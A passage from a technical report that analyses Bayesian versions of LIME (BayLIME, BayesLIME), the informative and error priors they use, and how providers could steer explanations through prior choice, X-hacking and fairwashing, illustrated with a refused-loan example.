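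People do read stability as a sign of accuracy. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) repeats each LIME explanation ten times with different random seeds, and treats a stability near 1.0 as showing that the linear model approximates the black box well. This inference is doubtful even for plain LIME, because with enough queries the linear fit becomes stable however nonlinear the black box is, and it fails completely when the prior is fixed.

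### Changes of kernel width

LIME's explanations also depend on the kernel width. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs of widths from a plausible range and explained the same input at both widths of each pair. They divided the distance between the two explanations by the difference in width and took the median. They used around 1,000 perturbations per explanation so that random sampling would add little to the differences. Informative priors clearly made BayLIME's explanations less sensitive to the width, while LIME and BayLIME with non-informative priors were about equally sensitive.

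They give the same reason as before, that μ0 does not depend on the kernel. This is correct but leaves something out. A wider kernel raises the weights and with them k, so the mixture itself shifts toward the data estimate. With s = k/(λ + k) again as the queries' share, a small change in width gives

change in explanation = s·(change in data estimate) + (data estimate − μ0)·(change in s)

The last term is zero when the prior mean equals the data estimate, and grows with the gap between them. In the loan example, a narrower kernel that halved every weight would move postcode's coefficient from 0.033 to 0.020 under the bank's prior, but leave it at 0.10 under an honest one. Varying the kernel width can therefore expose a false prior, which repeating the run can't do, although a large enough λ shrinks both terms and hides it again. Zhao and colleagues' score counts any movement as a defect,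 whatever the cause.

It is also unclear whether an explanation should stay the same when the kernel changes. Sarpong and Commey describe locality as a modelling assumption about which perturbations can represent nearby cases. A model's output might depend strongly on debt for cases close to one applicant and hardly at all for cases further away. The narrow and wide explanations should then differ, and a strong prior would hide a real feature of the model. *Regional Explanations* notes that nobody knows the true local importances in real applications, so an analyst cannot check which width is best.

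### Grad-CAM heatmaps as priors

Fidelity is a harder test for a false prior because it compares the explanation with the black box rather than with another explanation. Zhao and colleagues tested fidelity on three image networks (InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50) with priors from Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer to make a heatmap of the regions that counted toward a class, so, unlike LIME, it needs access to the network's interior.

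Zhao and colleagues varied the number of perturbations from 50 to 500 and, at each setting, used deletion and insertion to score explanations of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. BayLIME beat both LIME and KernelSHAP, though its lead over LIME shrank as the number of perturbations increased. Grad-CAM by itself beat BayLIME only when there were fewer perturbations than image patches to score. BayLIME's advantage was clearest at roughly 100 to 400 perturbations, which they call the most practical range.

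This is good evidence that a decent prior can improve a ranking when queries are scarce. But it is an average over many photographs, and a refused applicant receives only one explanation. Similarly, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) finds that a single linear explanation can match the black box well on average over a neighbourhood and still be wrong in the part of it that the explanation singles out for the reader. The paper proposes anchoring, which forces the linear explanation to agree with the black box at the input being explained. Without anchoring, allowing a larger explanation does not fix the problem and may make it worse.

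Turning a heatmap into a prior mean takes several steps. The analyst

- runs Grad-CAM to get a value for every pixel,
- divides the image into patches with LIME's default algorithm,
- averages the pixel values in each patch, and
- rescales the averages so that they are comparable with the coefficients of a linear model.

Each step has defensible alternatives. If a tenth of a patch's pixels have a heat of 1 and the others 0, the patch's average is 0.1 but its maximum is 1. Zhao and colleagues rescale by matching the largest absolute values, and acknowledge that there are other ways to do it. The choice of scale can change which patch ranks first. Suppose Grad-CAM gives patch A five times the heat of patch B, the queries give coefficients of 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B, and the prior and the queries count equally. If the analyst scales A's prior mean to 0.10, B's is 0.02, and the explanation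 is 0.075 for A and 0.060 for B. If the analyst scales A's to 0.05 instead, the explanation is 0.050 for A and 0.055 for B, so B ranks first.

The prior strength comes from the dimensions of the network:

λ = d·√(l·w) / √(i·j)

Here i × j is the size of the input image, l × w is the size of each feature map in the last convolutional layer, and d is the number of those maps. (This w is a width in pixels, not the closeness weight.) The idea is that each feature map resembles one perturbed image with some features switched off, so d maps count as d queries. The ratio of sizes then reduces this count, to imitate how LIME gives distant perturbations less weight.

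This is an analogy, not a derivation. All 2,048 maps come from one image passing once through one network, so they are hardly 2,048 separate observations. The discount could also have taken another form. The table compares the published values with two alternatives calculated for this report, one using the ratio of areas instead of side lengths and the other using no discount.

| Network | Input | Last layer | Published λ | λ with ratio of areas | λ with no discount |
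|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 299 × 299 | 8 × 8 × 2,048 | 54.8 | 1.5 | 2,048 |
| Xception | 299 × 299 | 10 × 10 × 2,048 | 68.5 | 2.3 | 2,048 |
| ResNet-50 | 224 × 224 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 64 | 2.0 | 2,048 |

For InceptionV3 with k = 100, the prior would make up 35% of the explanation under the published rule, about 1% with the ratio of areas, and 95% with no discount. A researcher could justify any of the three choices in a technical appendix.

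Zhao and colleagues had little room to exploit this because they applied one rule to a thousand photographs and could not adjust it for each photograph. A provider with a single decision to explain could adjust the rule for that decision.

### A prior that missed its target and still helped

Fidelity is hard to judge because nobody knows the right explanation. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by using two traffic-sign networks sabotaged with backdoor attacks, one with BadNet and the other with TrojanAttack. In a backdoor attack, someone trains a network to give the wrong answer when it sees a small pattern, called the trigger. An explanation of that wrong answer should highlight the trigger, whose position is known.

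The priors came from Neural Cleanse, which detects backdoors. For each class, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images to that class, and an unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues set λ to the number of classes because Neural Cleanse compares one pattern per class.

The BayLIME experiments scored 500 attacked images in two ways. Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the trigger, divided by the total area they cover. Distance is the average distance from the highlighted patches to the trigger, as a fraction of the image's diagonal.

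| Network | Score | Prior alone | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Overlap (higher is better) | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
| BadNet | Distance (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.212 | 0.178 |
| TrojanAttack | Overlap (higher is better) | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| TrojanAttack | Distance (lower is better) | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

The BadNet prior did not overlap the trigger at all, yet adding it to the queries raised the overlap from 0.385 to 0.406. It helped because Neural Cleanse's pattern lay beside the trigger, closer on average than the patches LIME had picked. Zhao and colleagues also blurred the pattern before using it, spreading importance to the surrounding pixels, because the smallest possible pattern would have left out pixels near the trigger. After blurring, the prior probably gave some weight to the trigger itself, and it gave very little to the far side of the image,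 where LIME sometimes highlighted a patch because of noise.

So the prior held much more information about the trigger's location than its overlap of zero suggested. A prior in the opposite corner would also have scored zero, but it would have pulled the highlights away from the trigger. The experiment supports using a prior that narrowly misses the trigger, but gives no reason to think that wrong priors are harmless in general. The gains are also modest, at 0.021 and 0.038, and the published averages have no error bars.

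The experiments gave BayLIME some help that ordinary users don't have. Zhao and colleagues replaced LIME's usual patches with small squares that suit backdoor triggers, and highlighted exactly as many pixels as the true trigger contains. LIME had the same advantages, so the comparison is fair, but the absolute scores would be hard to reach without knowing the trigger. An explanation of a refused loan can't be checked against a known trigger, so a provider could describe a badly wrong prior as nearly right with little risk of being contradicted.

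### The defence of borrowed priors

Zhao and colleagues distinguish between a prior that is good because it reflects what the black box does and one that is good because it gives an explanation people like. They call choosing the second kind "cheating". They accept that nobody can be certain a prior reflects the black box's behaviour, but think an analyst can be fairly confident that it does when it comes from a tool with a reliable record.

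The BayLIME paper also acknowledges that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", as the formulas above predict. It argues that a prior is evidence like any other, and that discarding evidence without a sound reason would be unwise. If there is proof that either the prior or the query results are untrustworthy, the analyst should leave them out. The paper adds that every Bayesian method depends on good priors, and that obtaining them is a separate engineering problem.

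I think this is a fair answer to the worry about honest mistakes.

 It does much less against a provider who collects several genuine priors and chooses among them after seeing the results.

In the loan example, with λ = 2,000 and k = 1,000, postcode falls below the debt ratio if its prior mean is under 0.04. Suppose the bank can get different prior means for postcode by varying the tool, the set of similar applicants and the scaling, and that these scatter around the true 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.03. None is biased, and about one in 44 is below 0.04. The bank has a 21% chance of finding at least one of these among ten independent candidates, and a 75% chance among sixty. (Candidates that share a tool or a set of applicants tend to err together, which lowers the chance.) The bank doesn't have to invent a prior, because the one it submits is real evidence.

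By Zhao and colleagues' principle, however, the other 59 candidates are also evidence, and the bank has discarded them because of the results they gave. Averaging all sixty would give a prior mean within about 0.004 of the true value. This kind of selection therefore violates the principle, but only someone who knows about the discarded candidates can tell.

The exception for sound reasons is also easy to abuse. A provider who dislikes a Grad-CAM prior can truthfully point out that Grad-CAM loses detail when it enlarges a small heatmap to the size of the image. Zhao and colleagues suspect this flaw caused Grad-CAM's poor scores on ResNet-50. The same provider could keep quiet about the flaw whenever Grad-CAM gave a convenient answer.

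Basing the prior on similar cases leaves even more room for prior hacking. Zhao and colleagues admit that they have no rigorous way to decide which cases count as similar. The number of cases also sets λ, so a bank that widens its definition of a similar applicant both changes the prior mean and strengthens the prior.

People disagree about which uses of prior knowledge count as cheating. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (2022) adds a penalty for explanations that are incompatible with what the user knows, and lets the user choose how to combine this penalty with the explanation's quality. This may well make an explanation easier to follow, but *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) points out that an explanation that contradicts an expert's expectations can reveal a real fault in the model. A method that favors explanations that agree with the expert may prevent the expert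 from ever seeing the contradiction.

### Later explainers with borrowed priors

*G-LIME* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds the prior from the model's overall behaviour. (Tan and colleagues' GLIME, without the hyphen, is a different method.) According to Knab and colleagues, G-LIME runs ordinary LIME on every example in the training set and aggregates the results into one global explanation. When it explains a new input, it balances three aims: fitting the queries, staying close to the global explanation and using few features. Li and colleagues report that its results are more stable, consistent and accurate than LIME's.

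*LIME Variants part2*, a tutorial from InterpretDL, the software library that includes the method, shows how the prior is used in practice. The prior is a global explanation computed from 2,000 ImageNet photographs with 3,000 perturbations each, or six million queries. The user saves it to a file, loads the file before each explanation, and sets the prior strength, which is 2.0 in the example. Five repeated explanations of a photograph of a fish then look much more alike than five from LIME. The tutorial compares them only by eye, without a score, and loading a file of false weights would also have made the five look alike.

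A global prior can also mislead when none of its numbers are false. Suppose postcode hardly matters for most applicants, with an average coefficient of 0.01, but matters a great deal in one district. Using that average as the prior mean lowers the refused applicant's postcode coefficient from 0.10 to 0.040. This is again below the debt ratio, so the explanation gives the usual reason for refusal instead of the applicant's unusual one.

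Other recent work uses priors that are harder to steer toward a chosen explanation. In *BELIEF*, Bora (2025) uses a prior that discourages coefficients from changing sign across runs, and reports better consistency and fidelity than LIME. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) centres every coefficient's prior on zero. Visualime's *BayLIME extension*, an independent implementation, lets users fix λ and α, but its documentation lists no setting for the prior mean.

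Independent tests of BayLIME's informative priors are hard to find. Knab and colleagues found no code for half of the LIME variants they surveyed, and say that BayLIME is often chosen for comparisons because its code is available. But these comparisons don't necessarily use an informative prior. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) ran BayLIME only with its default zero-centred prior, to keep the comparison fair. Zhao and colleagues had already found that BayLIME with this default was indistinguishable from LIME in consistency.

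Work in a neighbouring field provides some evidence that borrowed importance scores can retain the faults of the tool that produced them. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses LIME and SHAP scores as priors for training a smaller language model, rather than for explaining one. It finds that LIME gives similar words high scores in classes that the model already confuses, and warns that relying on LIME's scores alone may make the confusion worse.

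## A prior on the error: the BayesLIME quality score

BayLIME's priors change the coefficients, while the prior in BayesLIME, another Bayesian version of LIME, changes how reliable the coefficients look without changing their values. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which uses KernelSHAP's weights. Each coefficient comes with a credible interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability such as 95%, and the explanation as a whole gets a quality score. Users don't enter an expected coefficient, but they can enter an expected error, which affects both the intervals and the score.

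### Why the ranking stays the same

BayesLIME fits the same linear model as BayLIME but writes the error's variance as σ²/wᵢ, where wᵢ is the closeness weight. Each coefficient has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ², the same σ² as in the error. σ² itself has a scaled inverse chi-squared prior with parameters n0 and σ0². Setting these parameters is like claiming to have already seen n0 perturbations with an average squared error of σ0².

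In BayLIME's notation, the noise precision α is 1/σ², and so is the prior strength λ. Their ratio, which sets the mix of prior and queries, is therefore 1 whatever σ² turns out to be. The posterior mean is

(XᵀWX + I)⁻¹ XᵀWy

which is LIME's ridge regression with a penalty of 1. Neither n0 nor σ0² appears in it, so no setting of the error prior can move the debt ratio above postcode for a given batch of queries. Slack and colleagues state the same equivalence for KernelSHAP, though they write KernelSHAP with the same penalty. The original has none, so the match is exact only for the penalised version.

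*EBLIME* (2023), which proposes another Bayesian variant of LIME, describes sharing σ² between the coefficients and the error as a strong assumption that can limit BayesLIME's performance. Because σ² is shared, a prior that makes the error look small also narrows the interval around every coefficient.

### The density at zero error

Once the queries are in, the error has a Student's t distribution centred on zero, with n0 + n degrees of freedom and a squared scale of

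(n0σ0² + ns²) / (n0 + n)

where s² is what the queries show:

s² = (1/n)·[Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + Σ βⱼ²]

with β at its posterior mean. The squared scale is a weighted average of the expected and the observed error, just as BayLIME's explanation is a weighted average of the expected and the observed coefficient.

The quality score, P(ε = 0), is the height of this distribution at zero. Slack and colleagues describe it as the probability density that the explanation perfectly captures the black box's local behaviour. With more than a few dozen degrees of freedom, it is about 0.40 divided by the distribution's scale. Despite the notation, it is a density, so it can exceed 1. It also depends on the units of the black box's outputs, so expressing them as percentages instead of fractions would divide it by 100.

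By default, n0 and σ0² are both 10⁻⁶, so the score effectively depends only on the queries. Suppose there are 100 queries and s² is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. The table shows how other priors change the results for the same queries. Its figures are calculated from the published formula rather than measured, and the last column assumes that the default intervals are correctly calibrated.

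| n0 | σ0² | P(ε = 0) | Interval width, relative to default | Actual coverage of "95%" intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (default) | 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 900 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.99 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 2.8 | 0.70 | 84% |
| 900 | 0.01 | 3.5 | 0.56 | 74% |
| 900 | 0.0001 | 6.2 | 0.32 | 47% |
| 900 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.37 | over 99% |

The second row shows that a strong prior does no harm if its expected error is right. In the fifth row, the score triples even though the explanation and the queries are unchanged. The prior in that row is equivalent to adding 900 imaginary queries with a typical error of 0.01 to the 100 real ones, which have a typical error of 0.2.

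The number of imaginary queries limits how far the score can rise. To multiply it by m, a provider needs n0 to exceed about (m² − 1)·n, even with σ0² close to zero. Doubling the score takes about 300 imaginary queries for every 100 real ones, and a tenfold increase takes about 9,900. The provider therefore needs fewer imaginary queries when there are few real ones.

### What the narrower intervals allow

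A bank that can't change the ranking through the prior can still use the prior to make a ranking that favours it by chance look certain. In the ten-feature loan model with s² at 0.04, 100 queries give a default interval of ±0.039 around each coefficient, so the intervals for postcode (0.10) and debt ratio (0.06) overlap. A reader would conclude that their order is somewhat uncertain. The prior in the fifth row narrows the intervals to ±0.012, so they no longer overlap.

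The bank can now rerun the explainer with new random seeds until sampling noise reverses the order. In about one batch in 100, the estimate for debt ratio will be far enough above the one for postcode that the two narrow intervals don't overlap. With the default intervals, this would happen in fewer than one batch in 10,000. The bank would need to run roughly 10,000 queries in private, and the reader would see a clear result from the 100 it chose to report.

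To compare explainers, *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) took the 95% credible interval from BayesLIME and from BayesSHAP as each method's estimate of uncertainty. It ran both methods with 200 samples and the software's default parameters, except that it used all the features and did not sort continuous features into bins.

### How well the intervals hold up

With the near-flat default prior, the intervals are mostly well calibrated. Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and checked how often the intervals contained the "true" coefficient, estimated from 10,000 perturbations. This share, called coverage, should be close to 95%.

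| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal records) | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit (loan applications) | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet, four classes | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), seven classes | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |

Slack and colleagues call both BayesLIME and BayesSHAP well calibrated. That seems fair for BayesLIME, but BayesSHAP's intervals miss the target on COMPAS about 12% of the time, more than twice the nominal rate.

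Strong priors damage this calibration. The preprint version, *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), varies the two parameters in an appendix. With n0 at 100 and σ0² at 0.00001, coverage fell to 72.2%, below the roughly 84% that the formula gives for this prior with 100 perturbations. With a large σ0², coverage rose to 100% because the intervals were wide enough to contain almost anything. The caption describes the estimates as "not very sensitive" to the parameters, while the main text says that they become uncalibrated with strong priors. The main text is the better guide, since a 95% interval that is right 72% of the time would mislead most readers.

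Even a calibrated interval allows only for sampling noise, not for the possibility that a linear model describes the black box poorly, because the "true" coefficient in these tests is the one a linear model would reach with many more queries. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test, measuring how often the intervals contained the actual slope of an invented function whose slopes were known. BayesLIME's coverage didn't rise above 80% unless the intervals were impractically wide. They attribute errors of this kind partly to misspecification, meaning that the simple model has the wrong shape, and recommend intervals from repeated resampling of the data instead.

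Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test was not quite fair to BayesLIME. They gave it a fixed set of inputs and outputs, although Slack and colleagues designed it to query the black box freely. They also let it fit curves as well as straight lines. Still, a provider could truthfully report 95% coverage of the linear coefficient to a reader who wants to know the model's actual slope.

### Choosing an explanation by its score

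The error prior can't change the explanation from a given batch of queries, but it can change which batch someone picks. In a study with 31 people, Slack and colleagues generated explanations of handwritten digits using between about 3 and 3,200 perturbations, and used P(ε = 0) to select one. Then they hid the parts of the image that the explanation marked as most important and asked people to name the digit. More mistakes indicate a better explanation, because they suggest that the hidden parts were the ones people needed.

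People got 30.7% of the digits wrong with BayesLIME's explanations and 25.7% with LIME's. Both methods compute the same coefficients from the same perturbations, so the gap can't come from the formula. The gap is modest evidence that the score, under a near-flat prior, helps to find better explanations. The reported statistics are also inconsistent. With a standard error of 0.003 for each rate, the five-point gap would be about 12 standard errors, and the p-value would be practically zero. Slack and colleagues report a p-value of 0.028, which would fit standard errors of nearly 0.02.

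Nobody in the study inflated the score. The formula shows what would happen if someone did, because a fixed n0 counts for more when there are fewer real queries. Suppose the candidates all have the same observed error, with s² at 0.04:

| Perturbations | P(ε = 0), default prior | P(ε = 0), n0 = 900 and σ0² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| 3,162 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Under the default prior, the candidates score almost the same. Under the strong prior, the ten-query explanation scores much better, and the 3,162-query explanation would need a squared error about 60 times lower to beat it. Slack and colleagues divided each image into 20 patches, so a ten-query explanation has to estimate the importance of 20 patches from ten outputs. Its ranking would be mostly noise, and in the digit test it would probably hide less of what people need.

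This helps a dishonest provider because explanations from small batches of queries differ. A bank could make a hundred explanations from ten queries each, all with an excellent score, and submit one that names the debt ratio. The error prior can therefore help to change the ranking, but it does so by letting the provider choose among explanations, not by changing the coefficients.

### The case for near-flat priors, and what they cost

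As a remedy, Slack and colleagues propose keeping the prior uninformative, as the defaults do. With n0 at 10⁻⁶, σ0² could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without visibly changing the score. A reviewer can also check two default values much more easily than a claim about how large the error should be.

The price is that all the certainty has to come from queries. Slack and colleagues give a formula for how many. For features that the perturbations switch on or off at random, the total needed is about

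4s² / (w̄·(W/z)²)

where w̄ is the average closeness weight, z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and W is the distance from the middle of the interval to its end. (They call W the width, but the formula works with half of it.) With s² at 0.04 and weights of 1, intervals of ±0.04 need 384 queries and intervals of ±0.02 need 1,537. At the speed of the BayLIME image experiments, about 100 queries in 20 seconds, these would take over one minute and over five. The requirement also varies a lot between inputs. In Slack and colleagues' own tests it ranged from 200 to 20,000 perturbations.

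When a batch has barely more queries than features, the linear model can fit the noise, and s² then understates the real error. This makes the intervals from a near-flat prior too narrow. An honest expectation of the error, taken from similar inputs, would correct them, but an analyst who insists on a flat prior can't use it.

Choosing queries better is one way to need fewer of them without an informative prior. Slack and colleagues' focused sampling starts from a small batch, draws a pool of candidate perturbations, and mostly queries those whose outputs the current explanation predicts with the least certainty. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* argues that this rule ignores how close a candidate is to the original input, and adds the closeness weight to the rule. On German Credit, the new rule needed 180 queries to match the consistency that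 BayesLIME reached with 500, and on COMPAS it needed 70. But choosing queries also takes computing time. An explanation with 500 queries on COMPAS took BayesLIME 14.6 seconds, the new method 8.2 and plain LIME 0.11, so careful selection is worthwhile only when the black box is slow or expensive to run.

The same experiments suggest that a somewhat stronger prior on the coefficients can also be worthwhile, as long as its mean stays at zero. Consistency across runs improved until the prior's precision reached about ten times the number of features. At a hundred times the number of features, consistency declined on three of the four tabular datasets because the coefficients had become too small to tell apart.

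The score can be inflated even with a near-flat prior. s² weights each error by closeness, so a narrower kernel lowers s² even if the explanation fits no better. In the loan example, reducing every weight from 1 to 0.01 would halve the coefficients, because the penalty would then have as much influence as the queries. But P(ε = 0) would rise from 2.0 to about 18, with n0 and σ0² still at their defaults.

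## Searching for a desired explanation: the X-hacking experiments

A bank could run BayesLIME a hundred times on one model and submit the most convenient explanation. It could also search many models for one that predicts acceptably well and whose explanation supports a conclusion fixed in advance. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) call this search among models X-hacking, after p-hacking. The experiments in their paper, *X-Hacking*, involve no prior on the explanation, but they measure how often such a search succeeds and how long it takes.

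### Searching among equally accurate models

Many models can predict about equally well from the same data. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of one death. The models in the set may rank the features very differently.

For each of 23 public datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, Sharma and colleagues trained a random forest with default settings as a baseline and identified its most important feature. They measured a feature's importance by averaging its absolute SHAP values (the scores that KernelSHAP estimates) over 100 test cases. They generated candidate models with AutoML, software that tries out combinations of data preparation, model type and settings. Any model at least as accurate as the baseline counted as "defensible". The search succeeded if it found a defensible model in which the baseline's most important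 feature was no longer in the top three.

In the simpler version, the software ran for an hour with accuracy as its only goal, and the researchers looked through the results afterwards. None of the more accurate models demoted the feature for about a third of the datasets, while almost all of them did for a similar share. An honest analyst working on this second group of datasets would probably have reported the same change, so these cases show an unstable explanation rather than a successful deception.

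In a heart disease dataset, some models that beat the baseline also reversed the direction of height's apparent effect. An analyst could publish one of them as evidence that height protects against heart disease, without reporting the baseline.

The more deliberate version of the search optimized for accuracy and a low SHAP value at the same time, for the four most important features of each dataset. It kept the models for which neither goal could improve without the other getting worse. An appendix also defines a single score, which is the accuracy plus the weighted desired change in the explanation, minus a penalty for how obvious the manipulation is. If the best model has an accuracy of 0.9, the baseline has an accuracy of 0.7, and the baseline's SHAP value is 1, the suggested weight on the explanation is at most 0.2. Removing all of the feature's influence then adds at most 0.2 to the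 score, which is the difference in accuracy between the two models.

After 12 hours, the search had found no defensible model for 20 of the 92 features. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that those features resist X-hacking. But "defensible" refers only to accuracy, so the search may have failed just because the baseline was hard to beat on those datasets.

### How much faster a directed search is

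Sharma and colleagues compared random sampling with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next. They report that Bayesian optimisation was three times faster on average. For most features, it reached random sampling's best result about three hours earlier. For the rest, random sampling reached Bayesian optimisation's best result about 55 minutes earlier. The threefold figure is the ratio of these two leads, not a ratio of search times. If random sampling took eleven hours, for example, and Bayesian optimisation took eight, Bayesian optimisation would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

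The directed search first demoted the baseline's top feature within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets, and in less than six minutes on 14 of those. It took 2 minutes 17 seconds on one set of credit applications and 55 minutes on another. Some of these successes are more meaningful than others. The blood-donation dataset, for example, has only four features, so a feature that drops out of the top three is ranked last.

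Sharma and colleagues call this ten times faster than the undirected search. The comparison favors the directed search, because they checked the undirected results only after the full hour, and a suitable model might have appeared in the first few minutes.

Whether a feature can be demoted depends largely on how much of its information other features also carry. In simulations with two nearly redundant features, a model could shift credit from one to the other without losing accuracy, and this became harder as the features diverged. Sharma and colleagues say that if all the features are independent, nobody can manipulate their SHAP values without changing the model's accuracy.

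They propose two ways of detecting X-hacking. A reviewer with the raw data can run their own AutoML search, plot how the feature's importance varies across plausible models, and check whether the reported value lies in the extreme tail. A reviewer with the code can represent the analysis as a graph of steps and count the changes that separate it from the published description or from common practice. To prevent X-hacking, they suggest registering the analysis plan in advance, as long as the plan covers the whole range of models and settings. They present no evidence of X-hacking in real publications.

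The risk appears to depend heavily on the software. A follow-up, *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026), compared two AutoML packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. For each feature, it calculated the share of near-optimal models that rank that feature among the k most important. The hackability score is 1 minus the largest of these shares. When only a small loss of performance was allowed, AutoGluon scored close to zero on most datasets, while H2O scored markedly higher.

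Part of that gap may come from the measurement. Woźnica and colleagues used one importance measure for all of AutoGluon's models but measured H2O's neural networks differently from its other models, so importance scores might differ between some of H2O's models for that reason alone. A score of zero also doesn't rule out manipulation, although they say it does, because it only requires all the models to have one important feature in common. If income ranks first in every model, but postcode ranks second in half of them and tenth in the rest, the score is zero and a bank can still choose whether postcode appears near the top.

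### Fairwashing a model that stays the same

X-hacking replaces the model, whereas fairwashing, which makes a model look fairer than it is, can keep the model and replace only its explanation. This makes fairwashing more similar to prior hacking. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) demonstrated fairwashing in *Fairwashing* with an algorithm called LaundryML.

LaundryML searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate a black box. It gives each list a score, where lower is better:

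(1 − u)·(share of decisions that differ from the black box's) + u·(unfairness) + a penalty for length

Unfairness is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often the list predicts the favourable outcome. The user sets u, which determines how much appearing fair counts. As with the penalty in ridge regression, the penalty on unfairness acts like a prior, and this one favours explanations that look fair.

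Aïvodji and colleagues ran LaundryML on two random forests. From the lists that were at most half as unfair as the black box, they took the one that agreed with it most often:

| Dataset | Black box's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (census records) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism (criminal records) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

They then used a separate auditing tool to rank the features by influence. Gender ranked second in the census model but last in the rule list. The census result is good evidence that a fairly faithful explanation can hide most of a model's unfairness. The recidivism result is weaker evidence because the rule list mispredicts a quarter of the model's decisions.

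LaundryML can also explain single decisions. At the highest setting of u, it found a list for each of 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected that gave her the same outcome as the black box and showed no unfairness among people similar to her. These conditions were easy to meet, because each list had to match the black box only on the woman's own case. A list that rejects everybody would pass, since it matches her rejection and treats men and women identically.

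Later work has examined the limits of fairwashing and how to detect it. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) calculates the minimum fidelity a provider must give up for each reduction in apparent unfairness. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) warns that swapping in another model with identical predictions can make both explanations and the scores used to judge them misleading. It reports that its own evaluation method, AXE, detects this kind of fairwashing every time. That result comes from AXE's developers and doesn't cover rigged priors.

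### Many defensible settings and no right one

One response to all this would be to make providers use the correct settings. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that there are none. They distinguish cooperative contexts, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as an applicant contesting a refused loan. In a cooperative context, everyone benefits from the most informative explanation. In an adversarial one, the provider benefits from an explanation that nobody can contest, and it has several choices that help it produce one:

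- **The explanation method.** Four methods explained the same prediction of the same model for one person in the census data. SHAP gave a large weight to the first of twelve features, while DiCE gave the most weight to the ninth.
- **One answer among many.** A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. For each person in a German credit dataset, there were more than 100.
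- **The model.** On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.
- **The reference data.** Some versions of SHAP compare the person with a reference population. In an invented example with two groups, switching from the person's own group to everyone moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

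A reader can't rely on plausibility to choose between the results either. On breast-cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that explanation methods disagree because they measure different things, but they see this as the problem, since the provider chooses what to measure. They conclude that an examiner who can query the model should test it directly and ignore the provider's explanation.

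The examples show that disagreement can be large, but most concern a single person or dataset, so they give little idea of how often this happens. Two of the authors, Bordt and von Luxburg, have since applied a related argument to the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft in 2022. In a 2026 paper with Frohnapfel and others, they argue, according to Woźnica and colleagues, that disagreement between near-optimal models conflicts with the Act's requirement to report accuracy for specific individuals.

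The argument only partly applies to priors. Nobody can prove that one kernel width is right, but once the provider has fixed the kernel and the way of drawing perturbations, unlimited queries would give one definite coefficient. In the refused-loan example, that coefficient was 0.10 for postcode, but the bank reported 0.033. The bank can't defend its figure as one of several equally valid views, because it is wrong by the method's own standard.

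### How and why providers steer explanations

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) sorts ways of manipulating an explanation by the stage at which they occur. A provider can tamper with the data or the model. If it controls neither, it can still switch to another explanation technique, change the technique's parameters or implementation, or rerun a randomized technique until it gives the desired result. Rigging a prior falls under changing parameters, although the paper's only examples for LIME are the number of perturbations and the kernel width. Picking among small BayesLIME batches is a form of rerunning.

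To show how much switching methods alone can change an explanation, they applied ten counterfactual methods to one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One found no answer. Among the other nine, DiCE changed only the applicant's other investments, SEDC only the bank account, and WIT all fourteen features, setting the age to 278.

The motives go beyond hiding discrimination. A carmaker might blame a crash on the driver. A lender might discourage unwanted applicants by suggesting changes they can't make, such as doubling their income. A recruiter might tell a rejected candidate to learn Python and show an advertisement for a Python course beside the explanation. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on standard methods. Until then, they want regulation to require providers to disclose their method and settings. They accept that this would reduce manipulation but not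 end it. They largely set aside manipulation through the model, which Sharma and colleagues measured two years later.

### Priors compared with other choices

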